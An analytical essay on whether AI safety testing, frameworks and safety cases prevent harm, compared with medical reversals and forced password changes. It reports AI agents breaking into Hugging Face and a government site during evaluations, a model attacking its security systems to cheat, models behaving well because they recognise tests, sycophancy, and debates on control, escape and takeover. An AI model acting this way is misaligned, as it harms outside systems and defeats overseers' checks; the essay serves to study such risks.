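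OpenAI's pauses seem to weaken Anthropic's argument that a company cannot pause alone without falling behind, but they show only that a leading developer can stop briefly. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, later stopped more of it for 11 days, and still released a model in November that it said beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work. Anthropic was worried about much longer delays. Its announcement cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, concluded that defending a model's files against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". A company that promised to wait for that level of security could wait for years.

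### Harm caused by testing

The July incident began during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had given to AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer. During the evaluation, the agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed other incidents in which test versions of their models had accessed outside platforms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions another admission, about a break-in at an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim, and the total does not show how many of the incidents happened during safety tests or how serious they were.

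After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It continued smaller work under stricter rules and delayed some larger training runs, restarting one on 28 August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now believes that training its most advanced models responsibly requires cutting them off from the live internet. It also has its strongest models try to escape from the new system, to find weaknesses before another model does.

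Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use because it lacked those safeguards. Testers often have good reason to remove them, since a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. METR lists measuring a model's full abilities as a common element of safety frameworks. As tests of dangerous abilities become more realistic, their safety depends more on how well the model is contained.

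These break-ins are also the only actual harm that developers have traced to testing and thresholds. This doesn't show that testing does more harm than good, because any attacks it prevented would have left no record. Better isolation can also reduce the harm from testing without losing the information it provides. But an estimate of the benefit of testing has to subtract the harm from the break-ins, which the original argument for frameworks did not include.

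### Do the safeguards prevent harm?

Most of the evidence about safeguards consists of proxy measures. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The true figure could be much lower, because repeated attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses separate classifiers. The refusal rate alone therefore does not show how many attacks the safeguards stop.

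In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, but Astra could instead be better at recognizing traps. OpenAI also cautions that the figures describe test conditions rather than normal use.

When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, it planned to release the model soon but initially give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. By 27 October, eight weeks after it first rated a model Critical, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to ordinary paying subscribers. Help Net Security reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. The threshold therefore does little to limit who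 can use such a model, and safety depends almost entirely on how well those protections work.

Outcome evidence would require counting real attacks. OpenAI could compare confirmed misuse per million users before and after it strengthens a safeguard, or introduce the change to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. Even if misuse clearly fell, investigators would also have to check whether attacks had fallen overall, because an attacker blocked by one company can switch to another company's model.

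### Frameworks and audits in law

Governments have begun to require frameworks without waiting for evidence that they prevent harm. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar document. Both companies keep these documents separate from their voluntary policies, so a company can weaken a voluntary promise without necessarily breaking the law.

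Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the procedures reduced harm.

Outside evaluators may learn more from direct access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Apollo's findings on this claim would be closer to outcome evidence than a score on an artificial test, if such attempts would show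 up in the monitoring records.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### What safety engineers object to

Some companies now want to support their decisions with safety cases, like the one researchers have sketched for debate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

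Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three University of York researchers object that AI researchers have adopted the name but not much of the method, because most AI safety cases justify a finished model instead of guiding its development. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because the test planes did not crash.

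They also find gaps in the arguments. One published AI example uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. The explanation matters because a test without failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm a decision already made.

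AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in other industries, but that record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use. The record is also weaker than outcome evidence. Nuclear plants and airlines have adopted many other protections, so it is hard to say how much safety cases contributed.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection, because they apply during training and cover company operations and the investigation of incidents. A developer could still complete every document and be wrong about the danger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the York researchers cite, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's development.

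### The case for testing without proof of prevention

Even if testing doesn't prevent catastrophes, its supporters can argue that a company has to decide whether to release a model anyway, and will usually decide better if it knows what the model can do. Without tests, OpenAI might have learned of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities only after customers or attackers discovered them. Tests can also lead to smaller corrections. OpenAI tightened the limits on what Astra and a companion model would do after tests showed that the models had become easier to trick.

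This defence succeeds only if the results could change the company's decision to release the model, though a test that couldn't change it may still help researchers. Testing can also do harm if managers treat a clean result as proof of safety and relax other precautions. Reporting the upper bound on the failure rate, instead of the absence of failures, would make that mistake less likely. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, she found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

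It is also hard to know what a company would have done without the test. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every major launch since February 2026, so it might have improved Astra's protections even if the model had scored lower. But the August slowdown was announced the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion, which suggests that the finding did matter. Kaur recommends that, before they see the results, companies publish the harms they will test for, the rates their tests can detect and the rules for their decision. Outsiders could then compare the decision with the rules, which would give them better evidence of whether tests change what companies do.

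## Why practices outlast the evidence against them

Companies keep running pre-release tests without knowing how much harm the tests prevent, and other organisations keep practices whose benefits researchers have directly challenged. Researchers in medicine, sociology and safety science have proposed several explanations. Evidence from AI safety directly supports some of them, while others apply to the field only by analogy.

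### The six cases compared

| Technique | Argument | Proxy measure | Outcome evidence | Kind of adoption | After contrary findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Extra heartbeats predict sudden death, so suppressing them should save lives | Extra heartbeats per hour | A randomised trial found more than twice as many deaths | Routine medical practice | Sales fell by 75% |
| Human oversight | A competent person will catch the system's mistakes | Presence of a trained overseer | A few field studies, but mostly experiments on accuracy | Law | The legal requirements remain |
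| Preference training | A model trained on people's judgements will learn the intended values | Evaluators' approval | None published on harm to users | Commercial products | Developers added other rewards and tests |
| Debate | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Judges' accuracy on questions with known answers | None | Research | Researchers changed the format and tested the changes |
| Sparse autoencoders | A full list of a model's concepts would reveal dangerous ones | Reconstruction error and sparsity | None | Research | Google DeepMind cut back its work, while others continued |
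| Pre-release tests and frameworks | Tests find dangerous abilities in time to add safeguards | Test scores and refusal rates | None on harm prevented, though some tests led to break-ins | Company policy and, increasingly, law | Anthropic weakened a pledge, and OpenAI improved containment and kept testing |

Only the heart-rhythm drugs were tested in a trial that measured the outcome they were meant to improve. Most findings against the AI techniques concern proxies such as accuracy, so a developer who keeps using a technique is not ignoring proof that it fails. Continuing to use it can also be reasonable when the contrary results are weak or the alternatives are worse.

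Doctors gave up the drugs quickly, as DeepMind's team did with most of its autoencoder work. In both cases, a comparison with a simple baseline gave a clear result, and the people who saw it could stop without needing permission from a legislature or a customer. Two cases are too few for a rule, but they show that people sometimes abandon a plausible theory soon after a good test.

### How long medicine keeps contradicted practices

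*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how scientists wrote about claims that randomised trials had contradicted. In 1993, two large observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to less heart disease. Trials later found no such benefit, but half of the sampled 2005 articles that cited those studies still viewed vitamin E favourably. Trials had also contradicted an early paper on beta-carotene and cancer, yet about ten years later, in 2006, 62.5% of the articles citing it were still favourable.

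These figures probably overstate how many scientists still believed the claims, because those who had lost interest in vitamin E had less reason to cite the original studies. Articles that mentioned the contradicting trials were much less favourable to the claims. So some authors may have kept the old belief because they didn't know about the newer evidence or chose to leave it out.

In 2001, a Belgian trial found that keeping intensive care patients' blood sugar within a narrow range reduced deaths. A much larger international trial in 2009 found that the practice increased them. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Niven et al., 2015) used the records of more than 350,000 patients in American intensive care units and found that tight blood sugar control became slowly more common after the first trial and barely declined after the second.

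Doctors dropped the heart-rhythm drugs much faster. One possible reason is that the evidence on blood sugar was mixed, with a respected trial on each side. Another is that a doctor can stop prescribing a pill, whereas a hospital has to rewrite its procedures and retrain its nurses to change how it controls blood sugar. Niven and colleagues' data show that the practice continued, but not which of these reasons mattered.

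*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reports 64 reversals in cancer medicine among 1,542 randomised trials from three journals. The practices had been in use for a median of nine years (range one to 50) before the trial that contradicted them. These durations are minimums, because the reviewers counted from the earliest published proof of use they found.

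The nine-year figure covers only the period before the contrary trial appeared, so it measures how long patients received treatments that nobody had tested well. People sometimes mistakenly cite it as the time doctors take to abandon a useless treatment. Only 20 of the 64 reversals had a systematic review that confirmed them, and Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that some of the practices were never widely used.

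### Forced password changes

Many organisations have made their staff choose new passwords every month or every three months. In theory, a thief who has stolen a password loses access at the next change, and someone trying every possible password has to start again.

The monthly interval for changing passwords probably dates from the mainframe era. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford traced it to contractors for the US Department of Defense in *Security Myths and Passwords*, a 2006 post for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. As far as he could find, the contractors had estimated that their mainframe would need several months to try every possible password, so they chose a one-month limit. Other organisations copied the rule, and auditors began to expect it.

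Even on the contractors' assumptions, monthly password changes gave modest protection. If passwords are random and an attacker needs six months to try them all, the attacker is certain to succeed in that time when the password never changes. With monthly changes, the attacker has a one in six chance each month, and the chance of at least one success in six months is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. If a faster computer can try every password in a day, a monthly change makes almost no difference to this attack.

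The best-known American guidance on passwords has a worse reputation than it deserves. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, reported that Bill Burr of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a document in 2003 recommending password changes every 90 days. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* first appeared in June 2004, and Burr's appendix to the 2006 edition contains no 90-day rule. Its worked examples assume password changes every two or ten years.

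In the two-year example, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, so an attacker gets 4,380 guesses before the password changes. The guideline would have allowed about 65,000. At six guesses a day, the attacker would need about 30 years to reach that limit, so nearly all the protection came from the lock rather than the password change. This applies only to guessing through the login page, because the lock would not slow down someone who had stolen the password file.

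In the appendix, Burr also acknowledged that there was little data on the passwords people choose. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for data, found none and had to finish quickly. He nevertheless predicted that people would satisfy complicated rules in the simplest way and that, if forced to use random-looking passwords, they would write them on notes stuck to their monitors.

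There was already evidence that password rules burdened users, including a 1999 paper by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse cited by Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. Direct evidence about forced changes came from *The security of modern password expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010), which studied more than 7,700 real accounts to see whether a change would keep out someone who knew the old password. According to the FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, the researchers could guess the next password in fewer than five attempts for 17% of the accounts. For 41%, someone who knew the old password and had stolen the password file could find the current password within three seconds.

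These results weaken the argument for forced changes but do not refute it. In 83% of the accounts, the new password would have survived the first few guesses. The sample also left out accounts where the researchers could not recover any earlier password, so it probably excluded many careful users. The study measured how easily people could guess passwords, which is a proxy for how often accounts are broken into.

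The FTC noted in 2016 that there was still no controlled study of how forced password changes affect users' behaviour. It doubted the practice because surveys and interviews suggested that people who expect to change a password soon choose a weaker one. The case against forced changes was therefore based on a better understanding of how users respond to them and on the burden on users, not on data about break-ins.

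The UK's cybersecurity authority published guidance in 2015 that moved away from regular password changes, and NIST advised against them in 2017. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits organisations that follow it from requiring periodic changes, but they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Many organisations still require or recommend regular password changes. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) examined the public policies of 135 institutions and found that 36 required regular changes for everyone, 14 required them for some people and 18 recommended them. Together, these are half of the sample. Some of these institutions knew about NIST's position and rejected it. Others may not have known about it. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024)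 told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with thought it still recommended the practice. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the survey.

### Good scores and outcomes that nobody sees

An IT manager can report that every employee has changed their password in the last 90 days, but cannot easily report how many break-ins this prevented. A practice that improves a visible number can therefore look successful for years. Tight blood sugar control can look successful for the same reason, because a nurse can see from every reading that it is lowering the patient's blood sugar.

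There is direct evidence in AI safety that a good proxy score can protect a practice. DeepMind's team spent months lowering its autoencoders' reconstruction error, and OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that users had rated well. But both organisations changed course once they looked at something other than the favourable score, so a good score protects a practice mainly while nobody checks anything else.

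Outcomes are often hard to see, even for people looking for them. In an invented example, thieves break into an average of five accounts a year at a university, which then introduces forced password changes. Even if the changes have no effect, the chance of three or fewer break-ins the next year is about 27%. Managers could easily credit the new rule for such a fall. Doctors had a similar problem with the heart-rhythm drugs, because heart attack survivors who weren't taking them sometimes died suddenly too.

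The survey that found deployment evidence in only 0.8% of safety papers shows that AI researchers seldom collect outcome data. It is reasonable to infer that techniques last longer as a result, because no finding can force anyone to abandon a technique whose outcomes nobody measures. A researcher could test this by checking whether developers drop techniques for common, countable harms sooner than techniques for rare catastrophes.

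### Blame

A manager who abolishes a useless precaution takes a personal risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, whether or not staff have to change their passwords. After a break-in, a manager who kept the rule has a 10% chance of being fired, and one who abolished it has a 50% chance. Abolishing the rule then raises the manager's annual risk of being fired from 0.2% to 1%. These numbers are invented, but any manager who expects more blame for removing a precaution than for keeping it has the same incentive to leave it in place.

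Employees outside the security department benefit from abolishing forced password changes. Bentham's Gaze reports Sasse's finding that in numerous organisations each employee may spend up to 30 minutes a day creating, entering and recovering passwords, though forced changes cause only part of that work. The lost time does not come out of the security department's budget. Sasse's original research began because accountants at the telecommunications company BT objected to the cost of password problems at its help desk, which was tripling every year. BT's security administrators had not asked for the research.

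Someone who expects blame may prefer to weaken a rule rather than abolish it. In a comment on Spafford's post, a healthcare worker in Alberta wrote that a 45-day limit on passwords had led to more breaches, so the organisation was moving to 90 days. This is an anecdote, and the commenter gave no data on the breaches, but it shows an organisation keeping a weaker version of a practice that at least one of its staff considered harmful.

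In AI safety, the blame explanation rests mostly on analogy. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers who had used it, which shows that a human overseer can help a supplier avoid blame. It does not establish that agencies keep oversight for that reason, or that the public would punish an agency more for removing an ineffective overseer than for keeping one. An experiment could test the second point by describing the same accident to different groups and varying only whether the agency had dropped the precaution.

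### Income and careers

People who earn money from a practice have a reason to defend it and a reason not to test it. Haslam and colleagues found that industry at least partly funded 41% of the trials that led to a reversal in cancer medicine, compared with 78% of cancer trials in general. The gap fits the theory that companies avoid testing their established products, but it could also arise because companies mostly fund trials of new products, which cannot produce a reversal.

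However, companies will sometimes pay for a test that their product could fail, particularly when a regulator expects one. The same study found that industry funded nine of the 11 trials that led to reversals of targeted cancer drugs. Another drug, olaratumab, won accelerated approval in the United States in 2016 after a small trial. Its manufacturer withdrew it after a larger trial in 2019 found that it did not extend patients' lives.

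Anthropic worried that the cost of safeguards gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which is direct evidence of a conflict of interest in AI safety. Preference training also appeals to companies commercially, which helps explain why they continue it but does not show that they hide or ignore evidence against it.

The effect of careers is harder to establish. Researchers who have spent years on a method might want to protect it. DeepMind's team published its own negative results on autoencoders and moved on, but its members had secure positions and other work to do. Their example doesn't show whether a doctoral student whose thesis depends on a method would do the same.

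### Rules that turn a practice into a duty

Once a rule requires a practice, people have to follow it whatever they think of the evidence. The payment card industry's security standard is an example. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's website, companies that rely on passwords alone must either have users change them at least every 90 days or continuously assess each account's risk and adjust access in real time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the 90-day interval carried over from the previous version.

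Companies can avoid the requirement by also making users prove their identity in another way, such as with a code from a phone, and doing so probably improves security. But a company that relies on passwords alone can fail an audit for following NIST's advice unless it also assesses accounts in real time.

A legislature can even adopt a practice after experts have turned against it. In October 2024, seven years after NIST changed its advice, a European Union cybersecurity rule required cloud providers and other digital businesses to have login credentials changed "at predefined intervals". The rule does not set the interval, so a company could choose a very long one, but a company that used passwords still could not fully comply with both this rule and NIST's 2025 guidelines.

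A more harmful example comes from medicine. In the 1980s, many American doctors came to believe that breast cancer patients could survive and benefit from very high doses of chemotherapy if they then received a transplant of their own bone marrow cells. Patients sued insurers that refused to pay, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. In 1994, under pressure from Congress, the government required all health plans for federal workers to cover the treatment, although nobody had completed a randomised trial. The first trial's results, published in 1995, looked impressive, but four later trials contradicted them.

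Some unproven AI safety practices have become legal duties. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and California requires chatbots to make crisis referrals. It is too early to say whether these laws will keep ineffective practices in use, because many of the duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed its oversight duty, which shows that legislators can reopen a rule when compliance is difficult, but not that they would do so because of research on how overseers perform.

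### Imitation when nobody knows what works

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field similar. Governments and powerful customers can impose a practice, professionals can carry shared standards from one employer to the next, and organisations that are unsure what works can copy others that seem successful. Copying can spread a practice widely even if none of the organisations has checked whether it works.

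All three pressures appear in the history of password rules. Auditors required regular changes, security professionals came to see them as normal, and organisations without their own data followed published lists of "best practice". A reader who commented on Spafford's post defended such copying, arguing that very few organisations have enough data to assess their risks from scratch. That is a fair point, and copying is a sensible way to save effort if the original practice was based on good evidence. The password rules, however, apparently came from a rough calculation about a mainframe.

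AI safety frameworks have spread in a similar way, from Anthropic to other companies and then into law. This spread is well documented, but companies' reasons for copying Anthropic are not. They may have been unsure what else to do, expected regulation, or found Anthropic's argument convincing. Anthropic wanted competitors to copy it, since a safeguard can put a company at a disadvantage if no other company uses it.

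Looking at what companies copied could help separate these motives. A company that adopts a framework for its own reasons should adapt the thresholds to its own models and customers, while one that mainly wants to look responsible could copy the structure and wording with few changes. Comparing the documents would not settle the matter, because similar companies face similar risks, but it would be better evidence than the number of adopters.

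### Safety work that reassures

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper. The organisations then keep these structures separate from daily work to avoid disrupting it, and avoid close inspection that might reveal the gap. If Meyer and Rowan are right, such organisations will record whether a procedure exists but not whether it works.

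Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) applied a similar idea to workplaces in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for everything people do in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms and audits, and "the safety of work" for how well people are protected from harm. Some safety work changes the physical conditions of a job. Other safety work expresses the organisation's values, satisfies its internal procedures or shows customers and regulators that the organisation takes safety seriously.

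Evidence about whether a practice prevents harm can have little effect, partly because the practice may have other benefits. A weekly safety meeting that doesn't prevent accidents may still help a company win contracts or reassure its staff that managers care about them. A study that finds no effect on accidents leaves those benefits intact. This can happen without dishonesty, because the people who hold the meeting may sincerely believe that it prevents accidents.

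AI policy provides some direct evidence of reassurance, such as the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reliance on judges' discretion in *Loomis*. None of the 41 policies that Green surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this, but policymakers might also have thought such tests too expensive, or not thought of them.

This explanation is still largely an analogy when applied to company frameworks. In the case of Astra, a test result led OpenAI to restrict its own work, so this was not "paper safety", where documents only confirm a decision already made. A framework can reassure the public and still change decisions, so evidence that it reassures people does not show that it has no other effect.

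### Revising a theory to save it

When a theory fails a test, its supporters can often blame the test. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, considered this normal and sometimes right. He argued that scientists protect a theory's central claims by changing auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments or experimental conditions. He called a series of such changes progressive if each one leads to new predictions and at least some of these come true. If the changes only explain away failures after the fact, the research programme is degenerating.

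By this standard, the cardiologists who defended heart-rhythm drugs acted properly at first. They suspected that earlier trials had failed because those trials tested the wrong drugs in too few patients, but they then ran a larger trial that could clearly refute their theory. They were wrong to treat patients based on the theory before testing it, but they did not protect the theory from the evidence.

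Tatsioni and colleagues found that supporters of vitamin E argued that the contrary trials had studied different patients or used different doses. Other researchers could check these claims. The favourable articles on beta-carotene did not discuss the contrary trials. A theory can survive unrevised if its supporters cite only the older studies.

Research on debate between AI models is closer to the progressive kind. Researchers blamed early failures on features of the experiments, then tested those explanations, and some held up. Defenders of human oversight similarly attribute failures to poor design or poor training. Experiments give some support to the design explanation but less to the training explanation.

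Lakatos did not say how long people should wait before giving up on a degenerating programme, and he accepted that one might recover. Critics such as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that people could therefore never use his standard to decide when to stop. This matters more for a safeguard than for a theory in physics, because people rely on the safeguard while they wait. DeepMind's team partly avoided the problem by predicting in advance where autoencoders should do best, which gave it a reason to cut back its work on them when they did worse there.

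The same standard applies to people who believe that a model is dangerous. If they dismiss every good test result by saying that the model knew it was being tested, no test could change their minds. But evaluation awareness also leads to a new prediction, that a model will behave worse if researchers suppress its recognition of the test. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common. Evaluation awareness is therefore a legitimate reason to doubt that model's results, provided the suppression did not itself cause some of the bad behaviour. Someone who raises the same doubt about another model should be willing to run a similar experiment on it.

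## When it is right to act before outcome evidence exists

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a useful precaution because nobody has tested it. The standard example in medicine is the parachute. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, reported finding no randomised trials of parachutes in a search of medical databases. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a crossover trial, in which every participant would jump both with and without a parachute.

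The parachute joke rests on a serious argument. If a protection obviously works, we would learn nothing from a trial, and it would harm the people who went without the protection. But doctors have also thought some treatments obviously worked until trials showed otherwise, so anyone who uses this argument needs a way to tell protections that work from those that only seem to.

### How rare parachutes are

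*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reports a trial in which 23 people jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The investigators had also approached 69 people who did not take part, and who were flying at an average height of 9,146 metres. When people already believe that a treatment works, a trial may attract only those with little to gain from the treatment. A null result is then weak evidence about whether it works for everyone else.

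People also used Smith and Pell's joke as a serious argument for skipping trials. Researchers who checked the 822 articles that had cited their paper by early 2016 found 35 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. For 22 of those practices, someone had completed, started or planned a randomised trial, so researchers evidently considered a trial possible. Of the 16 practices with trial results, six showed a clear benefit, five failed, and five had mixed results.

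Even the successful practices were much weaker than parachutes. In the five cases where the researchers could calculate the number, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit. The 13 practices without a trial, such as mechanical ventilation for patients with acute lung injury, may include more genuine parachutes, since doctors are less likely to test what they don't doubt. But a doctor's belief that a practice is a parachute seems to be a poor guide to whether it is one.

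### What makes something a parachute

Parachutes don't need a trial because they meet three conditions. Harm is almost certain without a parachute, since very few people survive a long fall. The effect is huge, with only about one death per 100,000 parachute jumps. The mechanism has few steps and is well understood. The canopy catches the air and slows the fall, which engineers can measure by dropping a weight.

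In medicine, a treatment's effect is occasionally so large that a small trial without a comparison group can show it. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer. In the first 12 patients treated, doctors could no longer find the tumour by any standard test, and none of the patients had gone on to the usual surgery or chemoradiotherapy. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Such tumours almost never vanish untreated, so a comparison group would add little to the evidence that the drug makes them disappear. But a vanished tumour is still a proxy for survival, and doctors need years of follow-up to learn whether these patients live as long as those who have surgery.

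None of the AI techniques discussed so far meets all three conditions. Researchers have measured a large effect for some, such as preference training, but only on a proxy such as evaluators' approval. Most arguments for these techniques also depend on several steps, any of which can fail. And the harm is not nearly certain without them, since experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

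Disconnecting a model from the internet is closer to using a parachute, whose benefit is clear without a trial. A model with no connection cannot break into another company's systems over the network, and engineers can check whether a connection exists. OpenAI did not need a randomised trial to justify isolating its most advanced training runs after its models had broken into Hugging Face. But isolation works only if it is complete, and a model in training gained limited internet access in September 2026. Isolation during training also does not address how a model behaves after release. A narrow claim about one step is much easier to defend without outcome data than a claim that a whole technique makes AI safe.

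### Mechanisms and trials together

People trust parachutes partly because they know how they work. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that causal claims in the health sciences normally need this kind of knowledge as well as evidence about outcomes. Under the Russo-Williamson thesis, showing that a treatment causes recovery takes evidence that recovery is more likely with the treatment (difference-making) and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. An association with no known mechanism could be due to chance or a hidden common cause. Evidence of difference-making is needed because some other mechanism could cancel the benefit, as must have happened with the heart-rhythm drugs if suppressing extra beats helped at all.

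AI developers have good reason to take theory seriously when judging safety techniques. A trial measures an effect in one setting, and people need some idea of why the effect occurred to judge whether it will carry over to another. Developers face this problem constantly because they keep replacing their models. If a safeguard worked on last year's model, they can rely on it for the next one only if they have reason to think that whatever made it work is still there.

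The main objection to the thesis is that doctors have often established what a treatment does without knowing how it works. If the CAST investigators had waited to learn how the heart-rhythm drugs killed patients, more people would have died. Defenders can reply that doctors need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not how it works. A large, well-run trial can supply that evidence by ruling out chance and hidden causes. This reply answers the objection but makes the thesis much less demanding, since a good trial alone could then meet both requirements.

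On either reading, without evidence that a safeguard changes outcomes, a plausible mechanism is not enough to show that it works. The thesis does support using theory to interpret and extend trial results.

### Catastrophes that allow only one try

Waiting for outcome evidence doesn't help if the first failure would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this is the central difficulty with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that could.

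Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject a sharp line between "before" and "after" AI systems can take over the world. They expect a long middle period in which the systems can resist control in some situations but cannot take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer humanity. In their view, developers will notice and fix problems during this period, as OpenAI did while its models became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions about current systems that could prove it wrong. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument still deserves a reply on its merits.

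The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, became public and fell far short of catastrophe, and OpenAI improved its isolation and monitoring afterwards. This is the kind of warning that Barnett and colleagues expect. But developers can fix only the failures they notice, and they get no warning from a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. Which side is right depends on how much developers can learn about the failures of stronger systems from those of weaker ones. Experiments on current models provide some evidence about this, but they cannot settle it for systems that don't exist yet.

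Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their argument does not support using any particular safety technique. If nobody can test a technique on a superintelligent system before relying on it, nobody knows whether debate or preference training would work there. The natural conclusion is the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, that the system should not be built. A developer who argues for going ahead with an untested safeguard because it can't be tested is drawing nearly the opposite conclusion.

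A company that cannot observe the final outcome should still test the earlier steps. For example, it cannot run a trial of how well its monitoring prevents human extinction, but it can ask one model to sabotage a harmless project and count how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor usually misses sabotage by today's models, the argument for relying on it with stronger ones is weak.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

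Legislators face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may be useless or even harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

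*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before acting can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A long run without accidents can create false confidence too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% per flight, and the same calculation applies to clean safety tests.

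Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research in order to delay regulation. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, but it can't show that the demand is wrong. A company that benefits from delay may still be right that a proposed rule would not work.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden.

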